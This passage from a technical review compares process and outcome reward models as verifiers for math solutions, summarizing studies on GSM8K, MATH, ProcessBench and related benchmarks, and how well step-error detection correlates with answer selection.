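The belief that PRMs select better than ORMs goes back to four studies published between 2022 and 2024. Two found that PRMs were better, and two found almost no difference. Newer models have surpassed the ones in these studies. The highest MATH score in any of the four was 78.2%, which took 1,860 solutions per problem and a verifier built from GPT-4. In *SCAN* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reaches 83.6% on MATH with a single answer per problem and no verifier. The earlier comparisons between kinds of training labels could still hold for newer models.

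### Similar answers but different reasoning on GSM8K

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the earliest comparison, varying the feedback for both the generator and the verifier. They trained one generator, a 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which counts as process feedback because the solutions show every step. Another generator started from the same base model with five worked examples in its prompt. It sampled solutions, trained on those with correct final answers, and repeated the cycle, so its training used only outcome feedback.

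For each test problem, the system sampled 96 solutions and chose an answer by majority vote or by score-weighted voting with a verifier. With a verifier, it then returned the highest-scoring solution that had the winning answer. The team measured final-answer error, the share of the 1,319 test problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. Human annotators estimated trace error from 200 solutions per system. The last column below combines the two errors into the share of problems with a right answer and no wrong step. All figures are percentages.

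| Generator training | Selector | Final-answer error | Trace error | Right answer, sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 61 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 69 |
| Outcomes only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 | 73 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 | 81 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 | 83 |

With majority voting, the two generators were only 1.2 points apart on final answers, but the outcome-trained one had a much higher trace error. Its training kept every solution that reached the right answer, so it reinforced flawed reasoning as well as sound reasoning. In one example, this generator correctly worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2, which gave the right answer of 12, so final-answer error does not count the mistake.

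The choice of verifier mattered far less. The PRM's lead of 0.7 points on final answers amounts to about nine problems, and its lead of 0.9 points on trace error to about two of the 200 solutions. Annotators also disagreed about which solutions contained a mistake: trace error was 0.6% with the ORM and 0.5% with the PRM when counting only mistakes that both raters reported, but 8.3% and 6.5% when counting mistakes that either rater reported. These results do not show that either verifier is better. Both greatly reduced trace error compared with voting, which fits the earlier finding that this ORM's predictions agreed well with human step labels.

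The PRM showed no clear advantage in two further tests. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest verifier scores, final-answer error fell to about a fifth of its previous level with either verifier. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, which were outside the training data, final-answer error was 65.4% with the ORM, 67.7% with the PRM and 67.6% with majority voting.

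The abstract reports that trace error, the rate of reasoning errors among solutions with right answers, fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from an earlier system, PaLM-540B with worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from the generator trained on human solutions, after further reinforcement learning against an ORM and with an ORM as the selector, so the drop is not the effect of a PRM. The matching system with a PRM in both roles had a trace error of 3.8%.

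The design also made a near tie likely, because the PRM was in effect an ORM with a small amount of extra training on steps. The team had only 1,560 labeled solutions for the PRM, with 9,856 step labels, so they started it from the ORM's weights.

### The large experiment on MATH

A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, harder problems and far more step labels. They built the generator and both verifiers from GPT-4 and sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. In the conference version of their paper, the solution with the highest PRM score was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting.

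The PRM led at every value of N, and its lead grew as N increased. A larger pool contains more right solutions but also more wrong ones that might receive a high score by mistake. The widening gap suggests that the PRM made this mistake less often. Results by difficulty support this explanation. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, while the PRM's did not. The PRM was ahead in every difficulty group.

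The team also tested both verifiers on AP exams, which cover introductory university material for American school students, and on the AMC, a mathematics competition. The exams were too new to appear in the pre-training data. Each method chose from 100 solutions, and the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
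| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. On the three AP exams, much of its lead over the ORM reflects the ORM's weakness, because the ORM did worse than voting. In calculus, for example, the PRM was 17.8 points ahead of the ORM but only 6.7 points ahead of voting.

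OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the public announcement of this work, helped establish the belief that step labels are better. It describes process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance lost by using a safer training method, so a negative one means that the safer method also performs better. It also states that nobody yet knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

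### Why the large training sets were not comparable

The 5.8-point lead on MATH cannot be attributed to step labels alone, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. Because annotation was expensive, the team mostly showed annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these had to contain a mistake that the PRM had failed to detect. The team retrained the PRM as labels came in and used the new version to choose the next batch.

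As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K, the human-labeled data set, end in a correct answer. If the team had trained the ORM on these solutions, about six in seven of its training labels would have been 0. They instead trained it on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large that does not overlap with PRM800K. Training the ORM on a mixture of PRM800K and random solutions did not improve it.

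The verifiers therefore differed in which solutions they were trained on, how many there were, who labeled them, and whether the labels covered steps. The choice of solutions alone can have a large effect. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labeling the steps of convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling the steps of randomly chosen ones.

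### The small experiment with matched solutions

To isolate the effect of the type of label, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller verifiers on identical sets of solutions. The base models were pre-trained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. Human labels would have cost too much at this scale, so the researchers used the large PRM to label the steps instead. They counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave the label "negative" a probability above 20%.

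The team compared three forms of supervision. The table shows the labels each would produce for two invented solutions whose third step is wrong, assuming the large PRM detects the mistake.

| Source of the label | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large PRM, step by step | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Large PRM, whole solution | 0 | 0 |
| Final-answer check | 1 | 0 |

Each trained verifier then chose from 500 solutions per problem. Verifiers trained on step labels selected most accurately at every training size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next, and those trained on final-answer checks came last. The paper plots these results, averaged over three training runs, but does not list the values.

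The study's cleanest evidence comes from comparing step labels with whole-solution labels when the large PRM supplies both. The solutions and the labeler are the same, so the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues attribute the benefit to easier credit assignment, since an ORM has to infer which part of a failed solution was wrong.

A rough calculation shows why this could matter most on hard problems. If only 5% of solutions are right, an outcome label is almost always 0 and carries about 0.29 bits of information on average. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its location adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

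Whole-solution labels outperform final-answer checks for a different reason. The large PRM, which supplies those labels, can reject false positives. Lightman and colleagues consider its labels the fairer outcome baseline because they think MATH produces unusually many false positives, though they accept that readers may disagree. For a user who has only an answer key, final-answer checking is the realistic alternative to step labels, and step labels have a larger advantage over it than over whole-solution labels.

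The ORM selected worst, even though it was trained directly on the test criterion, final-answer correctness. An ideal ORM would have done at least as well as any other verifier on that criterion, so the experiment shows that step labels help a model learn from limited data. A much stronger model supplied the step labels and applied one consistent standard, so the experiment does not show how much noisier labels would help.

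Lightman and colleagues also use their curves to explain why process and outcome supervision nearly tied on GSM8K in the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues. In their curves, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison the earlier study made.

### Automatic step labels against an ORM

*Math-Shepherd* tested whether a PRM would still beat an ORM without human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues trained both on the same sampled solutions, about 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The ORM's labels came from the final answers, and the PRM's were hard Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step. Each verifier chose from 256 solutions by three generators. The MATH test used the same 500 problems as the OpenAI study. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

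| Generator | GSM8K: vote | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: PRM | MATH: vote | MATH: ORM | MATH: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM beat the ORM in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH. The team suggests the gap is smaller on GSM8K because its solutions have fewer steps, which makes an ORM's task easier. With score-weighted voting, the PRM's lead shrank to at most 0.4 points on GSM8K and to 1.1 to 3.2 points on MATH. Part of its advantage in plain Best-of-N may therefore be that it makes fewer extreme scoring errors, which matter less when the scores of many solutions are combined.

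Both verifiers learned from the same solutions, but the PRM's labels took far more computation and many more answer checks, and no person judged any of the steps. The result is evidence that more information derived from final answers makes a better verifier, not that labels of a step's actual correctness do.

The advantage also depended on the generator. With Mistral-7B as the generator and the base model for both verifiers, the PRM scored 37.3% on MATH, the ORM 36.4% and voting 35.1%. After reinforcement learning had improved the generator, voting rose to 42.3% and beat both the ORM (41.3%) and the PRM (41.1%). The team attributed this to the original reward model being too weak for the improved generator.

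### A near tie on MATH

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, asked whether verifiers trained on easy problems could judge solutions to harder ones. They trained PRMs and ORMs on MATH problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used them to choose solutions at all five levels. The base models were Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B, open models for mathematics. PRMs and ORMs performed similarly, though PRMs did slightly better on levels 4 and 5. A model trained on both kinds of data did better than either.

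Separate tests of the 7B verifiers help explain the near tie in selection, since each verifier was better at the kind of judgment its labels had covered. The PRM judged individual steps correctly 80.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the ORM. The ORM was ahead on final outcomes, with 71.7% against 63.5%.

Sun and colleagues also found that their ORM agreed more with the PRM than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues had reported a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and Sun and colleagues' result shows that the pattern is not limited to such problems.

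But here too, the training data differed. The ORM trained on the generator's own solutions, 32 per question, so it had the advantage of learning from the kind of text it would later judge. The PRM trained on the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K, but had the advantage of human step labels. A near tie could mean that the kind of label matters little, or that these advantages canceled out.

### What else could explain the differences?

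Step labels varied widely in quality, and a verifier trained on poor ones can do worse than one trained without any. Uesato and colleagues tried a verifier whose step labels came from automatically matching intermediate numbers. Its final-answer error was 15.9%, compared with 14.8% for the ORM and 14.1% for the PRM trained on human labels.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues checked the labels for 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four completions per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell with more completions, a known weakness of hard labels. The check did not cover MATH, where the PRM's lead was larger, and the training labels came from a smaller completer with eight completions per step.

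On MATH, a PRM trained on the automatic labels outperformed one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* gives two reasons for this. PRM800K contains GPT-4 solutions, which differ from those of the open generators, and the automatic data set was four times as large.

**The number of labels** is hard to equalise. If both models are trained on the same number of solutions, as in the small OpenAI experiment, the PRM gets more labels per solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes PRMs as far more costly for this reason. Spending the same amount on each model's labels would usually give the ORM many more solutions. The difference in cost is small where people must check solutions without an answer key, but GSM8K and MATH have answer keys, so their outcome labels are nearly free. None of the four studies compared the verifiers at equal cost.

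**False positives** affect testing as well as training. A flawed solution with a right answer counts as a success in the test, so rejecting it does not raise a PRM's score. Selection accuracy can therefore understate a PRM's value to someone who wants sound reasoning. Of the four studies, only the one by Uesato and colleagues had people check the steps of the selected solutions, and the differences it found between verifiers were too small to show which one selected sounder reasoning.

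The first comparisons almost always used mathematics problems. Some used AP physics and chemistry questions, but these are also quantitative and have definite answers. Uesato and colleagues expected outcome and process feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. By that argument, step labels could add more in other subjects. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* instead argues that ORMs generalise better, because outcome labels transfer easily between domains. Both are predictions about subjects that the early experiments did not test. Lee and colleagues later compared the two kinds of verifier across several domains.

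## Are models that judge answers well also good at judging steps?

Models that are better at judging answers are usually better at judging steps too, largely because stronger models do better at both. But the correlation is too weak to predict one skill from the other. An ORM from the Qwen team selects answers almost as well as the team's best PRM but is poor at locating mistakes. A small vision-language model matched GPT-4o at Best-of-N selection while judging steps no better than chance.

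Few studies directly compare outcome verification with step-error detection, so it matters which two quantities a correlation relates. The benchmarks *VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) test vision-language models, which read images as well as text. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers solutions to olympiad problems, and *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers software agents that operate a computer. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares solving with judging, problem by problem.

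| Study | First quantity | Second quantity | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Solving accuracy | Selection accuracy | 5 | r from 0.00 to 0.31 |
| Xu and colleagues | Step-error detection | Selection accuracy from step scores | 12 | r = 0.59 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Step-error detection | Comparing two solutions; forecasting the answer | 26 | r = 0.79 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Locating the first wrong step | Verdict on whether every step is right | 23 | r = 0.91 |
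| Wan and colleagues | Step-error detection | Outcome verification | 6 | r = 0.86 |
| Feng and colleagues | Solving a problem | Judging a solution to the same problem | 4, each analyzed separately | Odds ratios from 1.9 to 6.0 |

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the points for different models follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Tu and colleagues report their correlations. The other values of r are calculated from the scores in the published tables.

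### Five judges cannot rule out a correlation

Tu and colleagues examined whether models that solve visual questions well also make good reward models. GPT-4o wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a judge model scored every step from 1 to 5. The ORM and PRM conditions used the same judge and scoring prompt and differed only in which scores they counted: the last step's for the ORM and every step's for the PRM. This "ORM" was therefore not a model trained on outcomes.

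The team measured the correlation between solving accuracy and selection accuracy for five judges on two benchmarks. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the two accuracies were unrelated.

| Benchmark | PRM condition | ORM condition |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | r = 0.003 (p = 0.996) | r = 0.251 (p = 0.683) |
| MathVista | r = 0.116 (p = 0.852) | r = 0.311 (p = 0.611) |

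The paper concludes that better vision-language models do not necessarily make better reward models, which is a fair reading. It also suggests that the two abilities "are not inherently correlated", and five judges cannot show that. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r measured on n models is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With only five models, the interval around 0.003 runs from −0.88 to 0.88, and the interval around 0.311 runs from −0.79 to 0.94. A true correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with all four results. The intervals are likely too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent, and two of the five belong to the same Qwen family.

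The judges' selection accuracies also lay within about three percentage points of one another on MMStar and about two on MathVista, which leaves little variation for solving accuracy to explain. GPT-4o, the strongest solver, did poorly in both conditions, and in a sample of five, one such case can hide a correlation. It was at a disadvantage because it had to choose among its own solutions, and Tu and colleagues suspect that it overrates responses. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of 37 models, likewise reports low gains when models verify their own solutions or those of models from the same family.

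Comparing each judge's ORM result with its PRM result would address the question more directly, but the paper shows these results only as plots. Averaged over the judges, the ORM condition was better on four of five benchmarks, by 0.3 points on average, and the PRM condition was 1.7 points better on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. These averages do not show whether the same judges did well in both conditions.

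The team then built a 600-question benchmark, also called VILBENCH, on which PRM scoring beat ORM scoring for three of four generators. This is weak evidence for PRMs because the team chose the questions by how much better six open models did with PRM scoring than with ORM scoring.

### How general strength produces a correlation

Xu and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models on a step task and a selection task, using questions from science, common sense and mathematics. For the step task, GPT-4o inserted errors into reference solutions, and each model had to find the first error or all of them. For the selection task, each model scored the steps of five candidate solutions. Xu and colleagues then selected an answer in two ways, by taking the solution with the best score and by holding a vote weighted by the scores, and reported the average of the two results.

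The correlation between step correctness and selection accuracy is 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.87. With Best-of-N alone, the correlation is 0.48. Since the selection scores come from step scores, this experiment compares two uses of a PRM and does not test an ORM. In addition, the judge receives the correct final answer with the solution in the step task but not in the selection task.

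General model strength (model size, the quality of earlier training, and the ability to follow a complicated prompt) could produce a correlation of this size without any specific link between the two skills. If general strength has a correlation of 0.8 with step scores and 0.75 with selection scores, and nothing else connects the two scores, their correlation will be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The data are consistent with this explanation. The three closed models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.0, scored between 62.8 and 64.4 on step correctness, while the nine open models scored between 24.9 and 46.8. Among the open models alone, the correlation is only 0.28. However, the estimate is unstable. Removing only the weakest selector, InternVL2.5-1B, from the full set of twelve models raises the correlation to 0.74.

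Two models can differ widely in how well they judge steps yet select answers about equally well. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 29.1 on step correctness, slightly below the 29.6 that random scores would earn, while GPT-4o scored 62.8. With Best-of-N, Qwen2-VL-7B chose correctly 85.2% of the time and GPT-4o 85.3%. Xu and colleagues conclude that better selection requires dedicated work in addition to improvements in step correctness.

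Ruan and colleagues tested 26 models on a larger set of tasks. They altered 1,000 checked solutions to create eight step tasks, in which the model marks the steps that contain a wrong calculation, an invented object, a repetition or another defect. Two other tasks are labeled "outcome-based". Across the 26 models, average step scores and average outcome scores correlate at 0.79, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.90.

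Both outcome tasks differ from outcome verification in the usual sense, though. In the first, the judge scores an original solution and a version altered to contain defective steps. It succeeds if it scores the original higher, so noticing a bad step is enough. In the second, the judge reads the first few steps of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right. It is therefore estimating value, the chance of eventual success, which an ORM trained on unfinished solutions also learns to do.

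Model strength again accounts for much of the pattern. The correlation is 0.26 among the 11 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 0.85 among the other 15. The small models' step scores all lie between 22.6 and 34.6, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation is the same. One small model, InternVL2.5-8B, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the outcome tasks (66.9% against 66.3%) but less than half as high on steps (28.6 against 62.4).

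Failures to follow instructions also affect these figures. QVQ-72B-preview, a model trained for long reasoning, often answered the original question instead of doing the judging task. Its accuracy at forecasting the answer was 38.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between this forecasting task and the basic step task is 0.68 with QVQ and 0.86 without it. Output limits may also matter, because closed models could write up to 4,096 tokens on these tasks, while most open ones could write only 256 and so had less room to reason before giving a verdict.

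### Two closer comparisons

Wan and colleagues come closest to pairing outcome verification with step-error detection. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, contains recordings of agents doing tasks on a computer, such as changing a setting or editing a slide. Human annotators marked whether the agent completed each of 278 tasks and whether each of 5,634 steps was correct. A judge has to decide whether the agent completed the task and find the wrong steps, and it is scored on each with standard F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

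| Judging framework | Model | F1 on the result | F1 on wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 74.2 | 38.0 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3 | 27.3 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 37.9 |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 21.2 |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8 | 15.5 |

The correlation is 0.86, but with six set-ups the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.98. Three of the set-ups use the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and differ in how the framework presents the recording. These three rank in the same order on both measures, so here the two scores rise together without a change in the underlying model. One likely reason is that a framework that brings out the decisive screenshot helps with both judgments. However, CUAJudge and OS-Themis do not normally label steps, so the team used SeekJudge's step prompt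 to get labels from them, which complicates the comparison.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so there is often no final answer to check. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct. To get a verdict on the whole solution, the team asked the verifier to label each step. They used a separate prompt to ask for the first wrong step. Among the 23 prompted language models, F1 scores for judging whole solutions and for finding the first wrong step have a correlation of 0.91.

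This figure is high largely because the weaker models approved almost every step, so they missed faulty solutions and also failed to locate the faults. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, had an F1 of 28.2 on judging whole solutions and 2.5 on finding the first wrong step. The verdict on a whole solution is also a judgment about its steps, so the result does not show that a model good at checking final answers would be good at finding mistakes.

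The way a prompt asks for a judgment can exaggerate the difference between a model's skill at judging whole solutions and its skill at judging steps. On whole solutions, gpt-oss-20B scored 83.3 and the larger gpt-oss-120B scored 83.7. When asked directly for the first wrong step, the two models scored 45.3 and 60.6, a gap of 15 points. When the researchers instead took the first wrong step from the models' step-by-step labels, the scores were 57.8 and 64.8, a gap of 7 points.

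For comparison, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between two measures of step judgment: the share of steps that a model labels correctly and the share of cases in which it finds the first error. Models that do well on one measure therefore tend to do well on the other, but the second can still be much harder. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, scored 81.6% on the first and 65.8% on the second.

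### A strong outcome model with weak step judgments

The correlations so far mostly describe general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The two abilities are more clearly separate in verifiers trained for one kind of judgment. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, on both selection and step-error detection. For the step test, they split each N-step solution into N partial solutions, each one step longer than the last, and had the ORM score each of them.

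| Verifier | Type | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | ORM | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 67.6 | 73.5 |

The ORM scored 0.4 points below the large PRM in selection and 39.4 points below it in step-error detection. The ORM was also better at selection than the 7-billion-parameter PRM, even though it was far worse at detecting step errors.

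On ProcessBench, the ORM located between 19% and 41% of the first mistakes, depending on the problem set. It also reported a mistake in roughly half of the solutions that had none. On GSM8K, the easiest set, it passed only 46.1% of these solutions. A low score may reflect a correct step on a hard problem instead of a mistake, as with the outcome models that Fan and colleagues retrained. The ORM may also score unfinished solutions erratically because it was built to score complete ones.

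Even so, the ORM's score of 38.9 was higher than those of seven of the eleven PRMs compared, including one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, which scored 28.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ORM has considerable ability to identify step errors. Its size may have helped, since all seven PRMs have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Many of them also learned from labels derived from final answers, so their training signal was closer to an ORM's than the name "PRM" suggests.

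Two other studies found similar results. Sun and colleagues trained 7B verifiers on easy mathematics problems, and each verifier did better at the kind of judgment that matched its training labels. In tests by Tu and colleagues, VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter PRM, came second of five models on a benchmark of visual reasoning steps, with 66.5% accuracy. But it came last of eight, with 27.4%, on VL-RewardBench, which tests how well models compare whole responses. The team's 3-billion-parameter PRM, ViLPRM, did well on both, with 68.8% and 46.3%, so training on steps does not have to make a model bad at comparing responses.

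The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats telling right final answers from wrong ones and detecting errors in the reasoning process as different properties, and recommends reporting step-level scores alongside outcome accuracy. The Qwen results show why this is useful, since the two 72B verifiers would have seemed almost interchangeable on Best-of-8 accuracy alone.

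### Does solving a problem go with judging it well?

If the ability to solve problems helps models judge both answers and steps, it could explain why the two kinds of judgment improve together. The link with solving ability is well documented for judging answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that, across 21 post-trained models, those that solve problems more accurately also verify answers more accurately. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a strong, mostly linear relation averaged over all problems, but on hard problems verification accuracy barely improves as solving ability rises. A correlation measured on problems of mixed difficulty may therefore not hold on the hard ones, where a verifier is most needed.

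For step judgments, Feng and colleagues compared problems within each model instead of comparing models. They gave four language models the 3,400 problems in ProcessBench and recorded whether each model could solve each problem and whether it correctly judged the solution that the benchmark supplies. They then used a chi-square test to check whether solving and judging were independent. The test rejected independence for all four models on the combined data, but it was not significant for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K alone (p = 0.071) or for QwQ-32B on MATH alone (p = 0.125).

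With thousands of problems, even a weak association can produce a very small p-value, so the size of the association matters more. The odds ratio is one measure of it. Qwen2.5-32B judged 1,467 solutions correctly and 545 incorrectly on the problems it could solve. On the problems it could not solve, the counts were 428 and 960. The odds ratio is therefore

$$\frac{1467 / 545}{428 / 960} \approx 6.0$$

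so the odds of a correct judgment were six times as high when the model could solve the problem. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

| Model | Judged correctly, problem solved | Judged correctly, problem not solved | Odds ratio, all problems | Odds ratio within datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.9% | 30.8% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.7% | 61.3% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
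| QwQ-32B | 83.2% | 71.8% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 69.4% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Feng and colleagues call the association strong, which fits Qwen2.5-32B better than the other models. The correlation between the two yes-or-no results is 0.42 for Qwen2.5-32B but only 0.13 for DeepSeek-R1. The three models trained for long reasoning judged most solutions correctly even when they had failed to solve the problem.

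Problem difficulty alone could create an association like this. Suppose a set has 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. A model solves 90% of the easy problems and judges 90% of their solutions correctly. On the hard problems, it solves 30% and judges 40% correctly. Within each group, solving and judging are completely independent. These are the expected counts:

| | Judged correctly | Judged incorrectly |
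|---|---|---|
| Solved | 81 + 12 = 93 | 9 + 18 = 27 |
| Not solved | 9 + 28 = 37 | 1 + 42 = 43 |

The combined odds ratio is (93 × 43) / (27 × 37), or about 4.0, although solving a problem makes no difference to the judgment in either group.

The last column of the table of four models removes part of this effect by comparing problems only within the same dataset, then combining the results with the Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard weighted average of odds ratios. The association weakens but remains. Difficulty still varies within each dataset, especially the olympiad-level sets.

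Harder problems are also more likely to come with a faulty solution, and many models judge faulty solutions much less accurately than sound ones. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct correctly judged 95.8% of the sound solutions but only 36.7% of the faulty ones. It could therefore do worse on the problems it cannot solve simply because more of the supplied solutions contain mistakes.

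### What happens to step judgment during training on answers?

Following one model through training avoids some of these problems, because its size and pre-training stay the same. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using rewards based on final answers and no step labels. At intervals, they measured how accurately it solved problems and its ProcessBench F1 when prompted to judge solutions.

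F1 for step judgment and solving accuracy both rose on all four datasets. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 rose sharply during the first 80 training steps, while accuracy improved more gradually. On OlympiadBench, F1 rose steadily while accuracy fluctuated. The team concludes that solving and step judgment develop together, and that judgment often improves first.

Learning to follow instructions could also explain the early jump in F1. A base model does not yet do this reliably, so training may first have taught it to reason before answering and to finish with a usable verdict. That could raise F1 quickly without making the model much better at recognising mistakes. A comparison run that taught only instruction following would help separate the two effects.

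Final scores from other models also suggest that training for problem solving improves step judgment. QwQ-32B, which Feng and colleagues describe as trained purely by reinforcement learning, reached an average F1 of 83.7 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, reached 49.3, and the highest-scoring trained PRM in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, reached 78.3. QwQ-32B writes out a long check before its verdict, whereas the PRM outputs scores directly, so part of QwQ-32B's lead may come from the extra reasoning at test time.

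Training a model to solve problems is also different from training it to judge answers. When Fan and colleagues used TIPS to train models to judge answers, two Qwen3 models got better at detecting step errors. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct peaked early at detecting step errors and then declined, even though its judgments of answers improved.

### When one judgment influences the other

A model that does well at both tasks may be using one judgment as a shortcut to the other. It can detect a wrong final answer and then search for a step to mark as wrong, or find a step that looks wrong and infer that the answer is wrong too. Both shortcuts work on most solutions because wrong steps and wrong answers usually occur together, and both would strengthen the correlation between the two scores.

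*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tests models on solutions that reach the right final answer through an invalid step, so the answer and the steps should be judged differently. Models sometimes overlook the invalid step because the answer is right, and sometimes reject the right answer because the derivation looks suspicious. The paper also tests models on valid solutions that use an unfamiliar method, and they often mark the first unfamiliar transformation as an error. Such changes to a solution hurt models' ability to locate the first error most, and their ability to check the final answer less.

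A model can also give a bad explanation for a correct verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined models that compare two responses and write a critique supporting their choice. The models often chose the response that people preferred but gave a flawed critique, judged by its similarity to human critiques. When the choice was wrong, the critique was almost always flawed too. In a separate test on solving MATH problems, answers and reasoning rarely disagreed in this way. A right verdict for the wrong reason may therefore be more likely when there is no definite answer to check.

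Current models can be much better at both judgments than the models in most of these studies. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged 200 ProcessBench solutions from GSM8K and MATH. It identified the first wrong step in 85 of the 100 solutions with errors and accepted 97 of the 100 without errors. It had the reference solution and the correct answer, which made the task easier than the standard test.

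The researchers then used it to check 3,873 solutions from four generators. Among solutions with a correct final answer, it found a wrong step in about 5% of those by the Qwen and Phi-4 models, 14% by the Mistral model and 16% by the Llama model. Some of these will be false alarms, given its 3% error rate on sound solutions. For the rest, judging the answer and judging the steps should give different results.

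## Does finding wrong steps more accurately lead to better selection?

Finding wrong steps more accurately usually improves selection only a little, and mainly when the gain in step judgment is large. Across eleven PRMs that Zhang and colleagues compared, ten extra points of ProcessBench F1 went with about one extra point of Best-of-8 accuracy. Smaller gains often made no difference, and in one comparison of three PRMs trained on different labels, the one that was best at finding mistakes was the worst at selection. One reason is that Best-of-N accuracy depends only on final answers, so rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step doesn't raise that accuracy.

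### Better step labels, slightly worse selection

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on step labels from different sources and tested each PRM on finding wrong steps and on selecting solutions. For selection, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and the PRM chose the solution with the highest product of step scores.

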